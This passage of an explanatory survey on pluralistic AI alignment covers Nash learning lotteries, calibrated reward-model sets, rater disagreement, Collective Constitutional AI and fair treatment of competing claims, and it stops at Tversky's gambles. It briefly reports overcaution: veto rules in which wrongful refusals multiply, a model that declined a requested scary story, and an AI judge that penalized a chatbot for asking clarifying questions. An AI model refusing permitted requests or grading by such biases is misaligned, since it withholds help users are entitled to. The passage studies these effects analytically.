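No method can guarantee less distortion from the same data, because very different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible answers. A minority of raters, 19.9%, get a utility of 1 from one answer, S, and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 80.1% get 0 from S and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority picks S over any rival 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so S wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, because every rater values those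 answers equally. No method can therefore identify S from the data, and one that guesses will almost always miss it. S gives welfare of 0.199 and every other answer gives 0.080, a ratio of 2.5, which is close to the bound in the table.

This argument assumes one comparison per rater. If each rater made several comparisons, a method could in principle look for raters who keep choosing the same answer. Gölz and colleagues show that even then, the limit holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to all the others, including standard reward learning and Nash learning.

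Nash learning has a better worst case than standard reward learning, but it doesn't always give a better result. With the first set of utilities for the wool jumper, it would choose the majority winner, which gives much lower welfare than the answer standard reward learning would choose.

### Whether the lottery preserves the disagreement

When preferences form a cycle, the lottery keeps several answers in use but is a poor record of how many people favor each one. Halpern and colleagues write that it "records the unresolved disagreement", but in the soup example, 35% of the panel put A first, 40% put B first and 25% put C first, while the lottery gives the three soups 50%, 30% and 20%. A comes up most often because its probability depends on how decisively B beats C.

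An answer can lose probability when people come to like it more. Suppose 10% of the panel initially rank the soups A, C, B instead of A, B, C. The margin of B over C is then 0.3, and the lottery gives A and B 37.5% each and C 25%. If those people then move B above C, the probability of B falls to 30%.

The lottery also does not show how strong the disagreement is. If all three margins were a tenth as large, the probabilities would be the same, so a nearly indifferent population gets the same lottery as one with clear majorities. The margins are retained in the preference model but not in the trained policy.

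In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether different payoffs could solve the mismatch. They proved that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences always makes a chosen target distribution the only equilibrium. Defenders of Nash learning can reply that matching first choices was never the goal. A policy that matched them, suggesting the soups 35%, 40% and 25% of the time, would lose to one that always suggested B, by 52.75 to 47.25.

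The loss of minority views is more serious when there is a majority winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no votes are tied, Nash learning without a drift penalty mixes answers only when no majority winner exists. A yes-or-no question always has a majority winner unless the vote is tied, so if 51% prefer yes, the policy always answers yes. For the goldfish poems, it would write couplets every time, although a quarter of raters preferred the looser verse.

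A drift penalty softens this result. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either poem and the penalty has weight 1/β, the equilibrium odds of couplets are e^(β/4). The policy writes couplets 75% of the time at β of about 4.4, matching the raters, but more than 99% of the time at β of 20. Standard reward learning can also match the raters on this pair, at β equal to 1, so Nash learning has no advantage here.

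Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the result, arguing that a model should give the answer a majority prefers to every alternative, if there is one. They add that standard reward learning, optimized equally hard, also settles on one answer, sometimes one that the majority rejects. Liu and colleagues reply that majority winners are rare when there are many possible answers, but their proof covers small panels whose rankings differ by chance. Shi and colleagues claim only that Nash learning preserves diversity "at least partially".

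Munos and colleagues give a different defence of the Nash lottery, which is that it is stable. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the proportions switches a policy trained on rewards from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash lottery barely moves. The lottery is not stable, however, when a cycle gives way to a majority winner. Suppose members of the soup panel who rank A first gradually move B to the top. Just before B overtakes A, the lottery gives A about 62% and B about 37%. Just afterwards, B is the majority winner and A gets nothing, unless a drift penalty smooths the change.

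### The person who receives the answer

A lottery can keep a minority's favourite answer in use, but it doesn't direct that answer to the minority. A random member of the soup panel gets their favourite soup from the lottery 34.5% of the time and their least favourite equally often. If the chatbot always suggested B, 40% would get their favourite and only 25% their least favourite. The lottery's advantage is that it limits the loss if the people who like B hardly care which soup they get, while those who like A care a great deal.

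The game is played separately for each prompt, which partly answers this objection. For the user with £3 until Friday, most people may agree on B, and the equilibrium is then to suggest B. This works only if the user gives the relevant facts and the preference model takes them into account. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list sensitivity to context among the problems they have not solved.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, go further and give different lotteries to different users. They point out that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion only if everyone receives the same lottery. Suppose half of users get utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half have the reverse utilities. Every shared lottery gives welfare of one half, but a chatbot that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite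 and reach 1. Their algorithm trains one policy that accounts for the groups each user belongs to, even when groups overlap. It matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once and still needs only one comparison per user.

They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They measured welfare for six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

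| Method | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lotteries that depend on a user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group did better with a random cup than with Nash learning. Choosing at random did badly on the blue-sky question, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. Taking account of groups worked best in both tests, but the developer has to choose the groups before training. Two users who belong to all the same groups still get the same lottery, however much they disagree.

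## Sets of reward models that reproduce the raters' disagreement

To give different lotteries to different groups of users, the developer must choose the groups in advance. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a way to represent disagreement without knowing who the raters are. They train several reward models and give each a weight. If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, the reward models that score that answer higher should carry 70% of the total weight. They call this property pairwise calibration.

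### Three coherent rewards for a divided panel

If reward model j has weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1, the share of the set that prefers answer y to answer z is

$$\hat p(y \succ z) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y) > r_j(z)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives y the higher reward and 0 otherwise. The calibration error ε is the average squared gap between this share and the raters' share, over prompts and pairs of answers that the starting policy generates.

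In the soup panel from the last section, A beat B by 60 to 40, B beat C by 75 to 25, and C beat A by 65 to 35. A set of three rewards can reproduce these results, though no single reward can.

| Reward model | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours speed | 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Favours low cost | 0.40 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Favours flavour | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The speed and flavour models score A above B, and their weights add up to 0.60. For the other two pairs, the weights add up to 0.75 and 0.65, so the error is zero. Each reward model ranks the soups without a cycle, and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined by weighted majority.

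With two reward models, a developer gets the lowest error by giving a weight of 0.6 to the ranking B, C, A and 0.4 to the ranking A, C, B. The error is then about 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the best single ranking. But nobody on the panel ranks the soups A, C, B, so a small set of models can come close to the votes without containing the voters' actual views.

Even a set of reward models that matches the votes perfectly may not recover the raters' views. If raters split evenly on every pair of three answers, half might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. The same votes would result if half ranked them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, which would make B the favourite of half the raters. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any set that matches the votes, and they acknowledge that matching people's first choices among several answers would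 require asking raters for more than pairwise comparisons.

### How many reward models are enough

A set with one reward model per rater would be perfectly calibrated, but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough for an error of ε, however many raters or answers there are. The proof works like an opinion poll. Pick k raters at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the squared error of this small poll averages

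$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

At least one set must do as well as the average or better, so there is a set with an error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the error is at most 0.01, so the set is typically within ten percentage points of the raters.

The proof doesn't give developers a way to find the set, because nobody can observe the raters' reward functions. For a single prompt with ten answers, a perfect set needs at most 46 reward models. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, even with exact vote shares, no efficient algorithm can find such sets in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

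They also ask whether calibration forces a developer to include extreme views. They prove limits on the total weight of reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best single model, and on the damage done by removing them. But these limits are weak when people disagree a lot. Suppose the best single model disagrees with a random rater 16% of the time. If "extreme" means five times that rate, the theorem covers only models that disagree more than 80% of the time, and removing them could still put the set off by 25 percentage points.

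### Fitting a set to real votes

Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. For the goldfish poems, 75% of raters preferred the couplets. The first reward model scores the couplets higher, which amounts to predicting that 100% of raters prefer them. Because this is 25 points too high, the next model is pushed to score the looser verse higher. The method then resets the weight given to each model, ideally to 0.75 and 0.25. Majority labels would not work here, because they would hide the error that the second model has to correct.

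The researchers fitted sets of eight reward models, built on Llama 3 8B, to four data sets in which several raters judged each pair.

| Data set | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average share for the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

In PersonalLLM, the voters were other reward models rather than people. On all four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward model that casts its whole vote for one side. The improvement levelled off at about six reward models.

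That standard is easy to meet, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict that 75% of raters prefer the couplets, with zero error on that pair. The advantage of a set is that each reward model can be used to train its own policy with a consistent point of view. Halpern and colleagues approximated these policies, without training them, by having each reward model rank 100 generated answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, most of all outside the Reddit data.

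The differences in substance were modest. The first five reward models all picked cautious, neutral answers to the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, though the answers varied in emphasis and length. This may reflect the candidate answers more than the raters' views, because a reward model cannot pick a view that none of the generated answers expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) raises the same concern about raters, who can only choose among the answers they see.

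### Why raters disagree

Pairwise calibration reproduces every disagreement in the votes, including those that come from mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of such disagreements using the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They set aside pairs on which every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

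| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

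Most disputes involve style or an unclear task. The exact percentages are less certain, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Differences in taste in poetry are worth preserving, since a later user may share the minority's taste. When the task is unclear, the chatbot can ask the user what they mean. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command line, and the user could easily have said which they meant. The chatbot can also ask how technical an answer should be, since a physics student and a curious child need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. If raters disagree because some of them missed an error, checking the answer should settle it.

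The votes look the same in all these cases, so if a quarter of raters overlook a wrong date, pairwise calibration requires reward models with a quarter of the total weight to rank the responses as those raters do. Removing extreme reward models doesn't solve this, since a model that doesn't penalize wrong dates may match most people's preferences on everything else.

Ordinary reward models don't detect which pairs are disputed. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2. Its predicted ratings for the two answers differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed, and by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Reward models that predict a spread of ratings, a development of distributional preference learning, did better. Given one strongly disputed pair and one undisputed pair, the best of them picked out the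 disputed one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Automated tests of chatbots can also discourage developers from preserving disagreement. A language model used as a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. In a separate check of six unclear prompts where one chatbot asked for clarification, the judge penalized that chatbot on five.

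### Four ways to use the set

A developer with a set of reward models must still choose how to answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect many views. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers; the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Halpern and colleagues suggest similar uses for their set of reward models, and a developer can also merge the views into one answer.

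| Use of the set | Kind of pluralism | Who settles the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Show several views | Overton | The user, after reading them |
| Match the user | Steerable | The user, or the developer's matching method, before the answer |
| Sample one model | Distributional | Chance, at each request |
| Combine the views | None of the three, if only one view survives | The developer, through the rule for combining |

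The chatbot can show the user several views. For the soups, it would offer the quick recipe, the cheap one and the delicious one, with a line about each. The user then chooses, knowing more about their own evening than any rater did. The developer still decides which views count as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that choosing them carelessly creates false balance, for example by presenting a fringe position as one side of an even debate.

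Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both what such an answer leaves out and what it adds. Suppose people hold four views on car-free streets, and a chatbot presents five views, including three of those four. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but its validity would fall. They found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism published up to October 2026, and none examined a particular country or group.

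A set of reward models may not be necessary for this use. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training one small model to give several perspectives by itself. Halpern and colleagues prefer separate reward models because language models told to adopt a viewpoint have often produced stereotypes, but that evidence comes from models available by early 2025.

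**Matching the user.** Someone who says she is short of money gets the policy trained on the reward model that favors low-cost options. This suits personal assistants, and she needs to see only one answer. But pairwise votes don't show which preferences go together. Suppose raters split evenly between couplets and looser verse, and also between short and long practical advice. A calibrated set could contain one model that rewards couplets and short advice and another that rewards looser verse and long advice. If people who love couplets usually want long advice, a user who picks a model for its poems will probably dislike its advice.

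Personal reward models avoid this problem by recording who made each choice. A 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that treat each person's reward as a mixture of shared components, so a handful of choices is enough to estimate the mixture. *PAL* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that, on Reddit summaries, such a method was 36% more accurate than the previous best for new users and 1.7% more accurate for users in the training data.

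**Sampling one model.** The chatbot can pick a reward model at random, in proportion to its weight, and suggest that model's favourite soup. Each soup then comes up as often as the panel ranked it first, which isn't true of the equilibrium lottery. Every view appears over many requests, which is useful for stories and images. With either method, though, a user may get the answer they like least. Sorensen and colleagues consider randomness unsuitable where behaviour must be tightly controlled, as in customer support. They also point out that a harmful opinion would come up as often as people hold it, unless the developer first limits the answers to reasonable ones.

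Ordinary alignment training tends to reduce this kind of pluralism. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of language models' and people's answers to opinion surveys, where 0 means the distributions match. Llama 2 13B's distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it. Most of the other models they tested also moved away from the human answers.

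**Combining the views.** The developer can treat the reward models as a jury, score each answer with every model and merge the scores. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for this:

$$w_a = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-a}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

Here u_i is juror i's score and a is the developer's aversion to inequality. At a = 1, the rule is the geometric mean. Suppose three jurors give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 3, and another answer 6, 6 and 6. At a = 0, the rule is a plain average and the first answer wins by 7 to 6. At a = 2, the second wins by 6 to 5.4. As a grows without limit, only the lowest score matters.

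Like Harsanyi's sum, these rules need scores that are comparable between jurors. Pairwise calibration depends only on each reward model's ranking, so tripling one model's rewards would leave the calibration unchanged but could reverse the order of the average scores. Letting the models vote avoids this problem, but on the soups their votes form the same cycle as the panel's. A chatbot can also write a consensus statement that draws on several views, although people with opposite wishes may accept only a vague one.

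### Echo chambers, small groups and common rules

A model that adapts to each user may confirm people in what they already think. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the set small, so that nobody gets a model tailored to them. They don't test whether this helps, and it seems a limited protection, because someone who always picks the model that shares their politics will hear agreement however many models there are. For political questions, showing several views is a better answer. Preferences about things like length or format are of little concern, since always getting short answers doesn't confirm a person's beliefs.

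The preferences of small groups are hard to estimate precisely. If 20% of a group prefer an answer and the developer asks 25 of its members, the estimate will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. With 400 members, it would be off by about 2. Wu and Bodhwani discuss partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for everyone. This reduces random error, but it can make a group look more like the majority than it is. Exaggerating the differences between groups is also a mistake, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups agree.

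Halpern and colleagues don't use groups, so they don't have to define them, but a good average fit can then hide a bad fit for some raters. Leaving out a 5% minority on a pair adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences gets both badly wrong but still matches the overall 50-50 split. A developer can detect this only by recording who the raters are, at least for testing.

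Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. If one reward model in the set rewards explaining how to make a poison, matching would let a poisoner choose that reward model, and sampling would give some users the explanation at random. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise calibration may be wrong for highly sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A developer can still use the set to apply a common rule. Zhang and colleagues mention refusing whenever any user thinks the model should, which would make one reward model that favours refusal enough to trigger it.

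If any single reward model can veto an answer, wrongful refusals become more common as the set grows. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a set of four would refuse 19% of them and a set of twenty would refuse 64%. A developer could require two or three rejections instead of one, but must then decide how many people's objections are enough to stop an answer.

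## Collective Constitutional AI and settling disagreement by shared principles

When a chatbot has to treat everyone alike, its developer can ask people to agree on rules instead of counting their votes on each answer. Two people with opposite views on abortion may both accept that a chatbot should set out each side fairly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that tests ways for the public to influence technology, tried this with members of the US public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how principles from a public vote replaced those Anthropic had chosen for Constitutional AI.

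### Who took part and how their votes counted

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor submissions.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that no principle could meet, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

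Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This multiplies the shares of each group g that agree. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group, or just over 85% of each if both groups supported it equally. The researchers arrived at this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's standard constitution.

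*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. It is stricter than an ordinary majority vote, and the smaller group has as much influence as the larger one. But the score protects only the groups that Polis finds. A religious minority of 4% who vote like everyone else on most statements won't form a group, and they can lose 96 to 4 on the one statement they care about. A team in an earlier OpenAI grant programme ran into this problem when it used majority voting. In every session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

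Most statements caused little conflict. On the median statement, the gap between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Agreement is less impressive on statements such as "The AI should be kind", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out.

Where the two groups did disagree, the process usually left the disputed statements out of the constitution. It excluded both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers published the votes but did not use the rejected statements in training. They had considered keeping every statement and using the more popular ones more often in training, which would have preserved some of the conflict because the two opposing statements would both have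 affected the model.

### How the trained model differed

The public constitution has 75 principles, each reworded as an instruction for comparing answers, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's standard constitution. The public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the standard model's rating was 22 points higher, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes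 when a question gives too little information.

The public model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard model, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the principles resolved a conflict, because people who disagree about politics had agreed that a chatbot should be impartial, though this leaves users who want its opinion worse off.

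The public principles did not settle other conflicts. One favours the response that is "least scary", while others favour the most creative or most helpful one. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model declined. Participants voted separately on the statements behind these principles, and nobody asked them which should take priority. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model.

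Chance plays a part in these trade-offs. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model applies one principle at a time when it compares answers. The same two stories can therefore get opposite labels, depending on which principle is applied. If the reward model doesn't receive the principle as input, this is another case of hidden context, like the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in Anthropic's earlier data. An idea that appears in several principles is also applied more often. The Collective Constitutional AI researchers merged similar statements to limit this, but at least four of the 75 principles still call for truthfulness or accuracy in slightly different words, and only one is about being scary.

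The scary story is an anecdote, and two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy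 theories.

Anthropic's participants had voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them, whereas OpenAI's participants judged actual answers, and researchers and AI models inferred rules from their judgments. This ties the rules to real cases, but OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI then decided in an internal review which changes to adopt, considering risks that people cannot see in a single conversation, such as a permissive rule allowing mass manipulation. Those risks are a good reason not to adopt a crowd's preferences automatically, but the process gave the public only an advisory role.

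OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined those disagreements using data from the same study. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full data set keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones, while the core version keeps up to four popular criteria that are compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core version leaves out two criteria that had positive average ratings: omitting religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and including relevant Islamic context.

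Even the full version loses disagreement when the researchers use it to score answers, because they average the ratings for each criterion. If half of the participants rate a criterion at 10 and the other half at −10, it affects the score no more than if nobody cared about it. In a test on new answers, the full and core scores matched the crowd's ordering of two answers 75% and 76% of the time, respectively. Dropping the conflicts did not reduce the match, but the test compared the scores with an average ranking, so it could hardly have detected a worse match with minority preferences.

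These exercises also cover only one part of development. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should influence other decisions too, including whether to build a system at all and which data to train it on. A small number of people now make most of these decisions.

### The case against preferences as the target

Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects both aggregate what people say they want, whether from rules or from answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. Their argument has roughly four steps:

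1. People form preferences from their values and their reasons, so preferences are not basic. Someone may prefer a blunt answer because she values honesty or because she has a train to catch.
2. One person's preferences change over time and between contexts, and she may have no common scale for her values. A general assistant therefore cannot just maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
3. Adding up many people's preferences may not track their welfare or what they would find acceptable. It also confuses what people prefer overall with their judgments by a particular standard.
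4. An AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems can have different norms.

Anthropic's harmlessness data illustrate the third step. Workers who picked the more harmful reply were applying a standard, so their choices did not show which reply they wanted. An example of the fourth step is two people who would each like to ban the other's favourite books but can still agree that a librarian should find whatever a reader asks for.

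The first three steps give good reasons to think a single reward leaves something out, but they don't establish the fourth. A developer could keep preferences as the target and represent them in more detail, for example with several numbers per answer or with rankings that leave some pairs unordered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such methods themselves. Their case for agreed norms also depends on the moral premise that a system's rules should be acceptable to each person they affect. This premise is contractualist. Contractualists typically compare people's objections one at a time, so someone who would lose a lot can have the strongest objection to a rule even if small gains to many others add up to more.

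Role-based norms also work best when the role is narrow. Librarians have had a long time to develop their norms. A general-purpose chatbot may act as a tutor, a clerk and a confidant in one afternoon, and people who agree on how it should behave as a tutor may disagree on how it should behave in its other roles.

### Fair treatment of claims

The political philosopher Iason Gabriel has defended a version of this moral premise. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of competing claims.

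Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will get a tenant to leave. One common view is that AI should follow its user's intentions, which gives no weight to the tenant. Another is that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, but this doesn't settle how to weigh help to the landlord against harm to the tenant. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both views are therefore incomplete. They also think neither view takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects, who may have very different values. They conclude that AI should follow principles that result from fair processes. Such principles might let the chatbot put the landlord's case firmly but forbid it to misstate the tenant's rights.

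A claim is different from a desire. In Hare's example, the driver may want the parking space more than the owner wants the bicycle left alone, but that doesn't mean anyone owes him the space.

People also disagree about which processes are fair. Majority voting and group-aware consensus can select different principles, and choosing between them requires a standard that neither provides. A process that is fair among its participants can also be unfair to others. Anthropic's sample contained only US adults, but a chatbot's users may live anywhere. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that society actively endorses. By that standard, Anthropic's experiment was only a start, because participants voted on each other's statements but did not discuss them.

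Claims can also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which can require randomness. If two patients have claims of strength 6 and 4 to the last appointment, a weighted lottery gives the second patient a 40% chance, whereas always favouring the stronger claim gives them none. A lottery preserves the weaker claim, but it suits only some conflicts, since a chatbot that deceived a random 40% of tenants would not be treating them fairly.

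### The desire theorist's reply

Desire theorists, who think that desires are what ultimately matter, can reply that agreement is valuable only because of what people want. If everyone accepts a rule, it probably serves most of their desires fairly well. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, start from the observation that people also care about how decisions get made. A user might accept a rule after losing a vote on it but resent the same rule if a company imposed it. A desire theorist can count this resentment along with everything else people want. The reply fits Anthropic's experiment well, since a vote for a rule is itself a stated preference.

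It is less convincing about people who have stopped wanting fair treatment. Suppose the tenant is so used to being cheated that she no longer minds. If only her actual desires count, deceiving her matters less than deceiving someone who still expects honesty. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, she is still owed a justification. The desire theorist could count what she would want if she were less discouraged, much as Harsanyi counted what the man with pneumonia would want if he knew the facts. But deciding that discouragement has distorted her desires rather than just changed them seems to require a standard that her desires don't provide.

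Contractualists can't ignore desires either. Whether someone could accept a rule depends partly on what she wants from life, and people would have little reason to object to a rule that frustrated nobody's desires.

### Who applies the principles

The practical objection is that principles often conflict when someone applies them, so the result depends on that person's discretion. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer can aim to be medically accurate, to refer the user to an expert or to reduce anxiety, and people who rank these aims differently will prefer different answers.

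To measure how often principles conflict, they used the 21 statements that started Anthropic's public vote as principles and applied them to two sets of safety comparisons labelled by people. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

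Human labels sometimes went against the principles even when the principles agreed on the better answer. This happened in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters had not been asked to follow these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also judged which answer the principles favored.

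Buyl and colleagues also estimate how each rater or model ranks the principles. They give each principle c a weight w, so that the chance of its prevailing over a conflicting principle c′ is

$$\sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This applies the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of answers. It makes a model's discretion easier to inspect, since a developer could discover that the model usually puts helpfulness above privacy. But a single weight per principle cannot capture when the order should change. For example, privacy should normally come first when a user asks for a stranger's home address, and helpfulness when they ask for a company's phone number.

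Rewriting the list of principles doesn't remove the need for discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that dropping controversial principles reduces conflict but can leave more cases where no principle favours either answer. Anthropic's public constitution lacks both statements about liberty and the common good, but a user can still ask whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the model has to respond. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that many of these judgments appear only in the answers a model gives after release, so an audit of older answers from another source can miss them.

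Courts manage a similar problem by giving reasons and following precedents. Huang and colleagues suggest a comparable process for AI, in which members of the public judge how a model should behave in particular cases. For example, they could decide whether the "least scary" principle should prevail when an adult asks for a horror story. Each ruling would settle a conflict that the constitution left to the model, but someone would still have to decide which later requests were similar enough for it to apply.

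## Tversky's gambles and cycles in one person's choices

One person's reasons for choosing can conflict, just as principles can conflict when a single model applies them. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which such conflicts made individual people's choices cyclic. No reward model can represent cyclic choices, even if it learns from only one rater.

### Five gambles

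In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked students to choose between two gambles at a time. Each gamble paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize (dollars) | Expected winnings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
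| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

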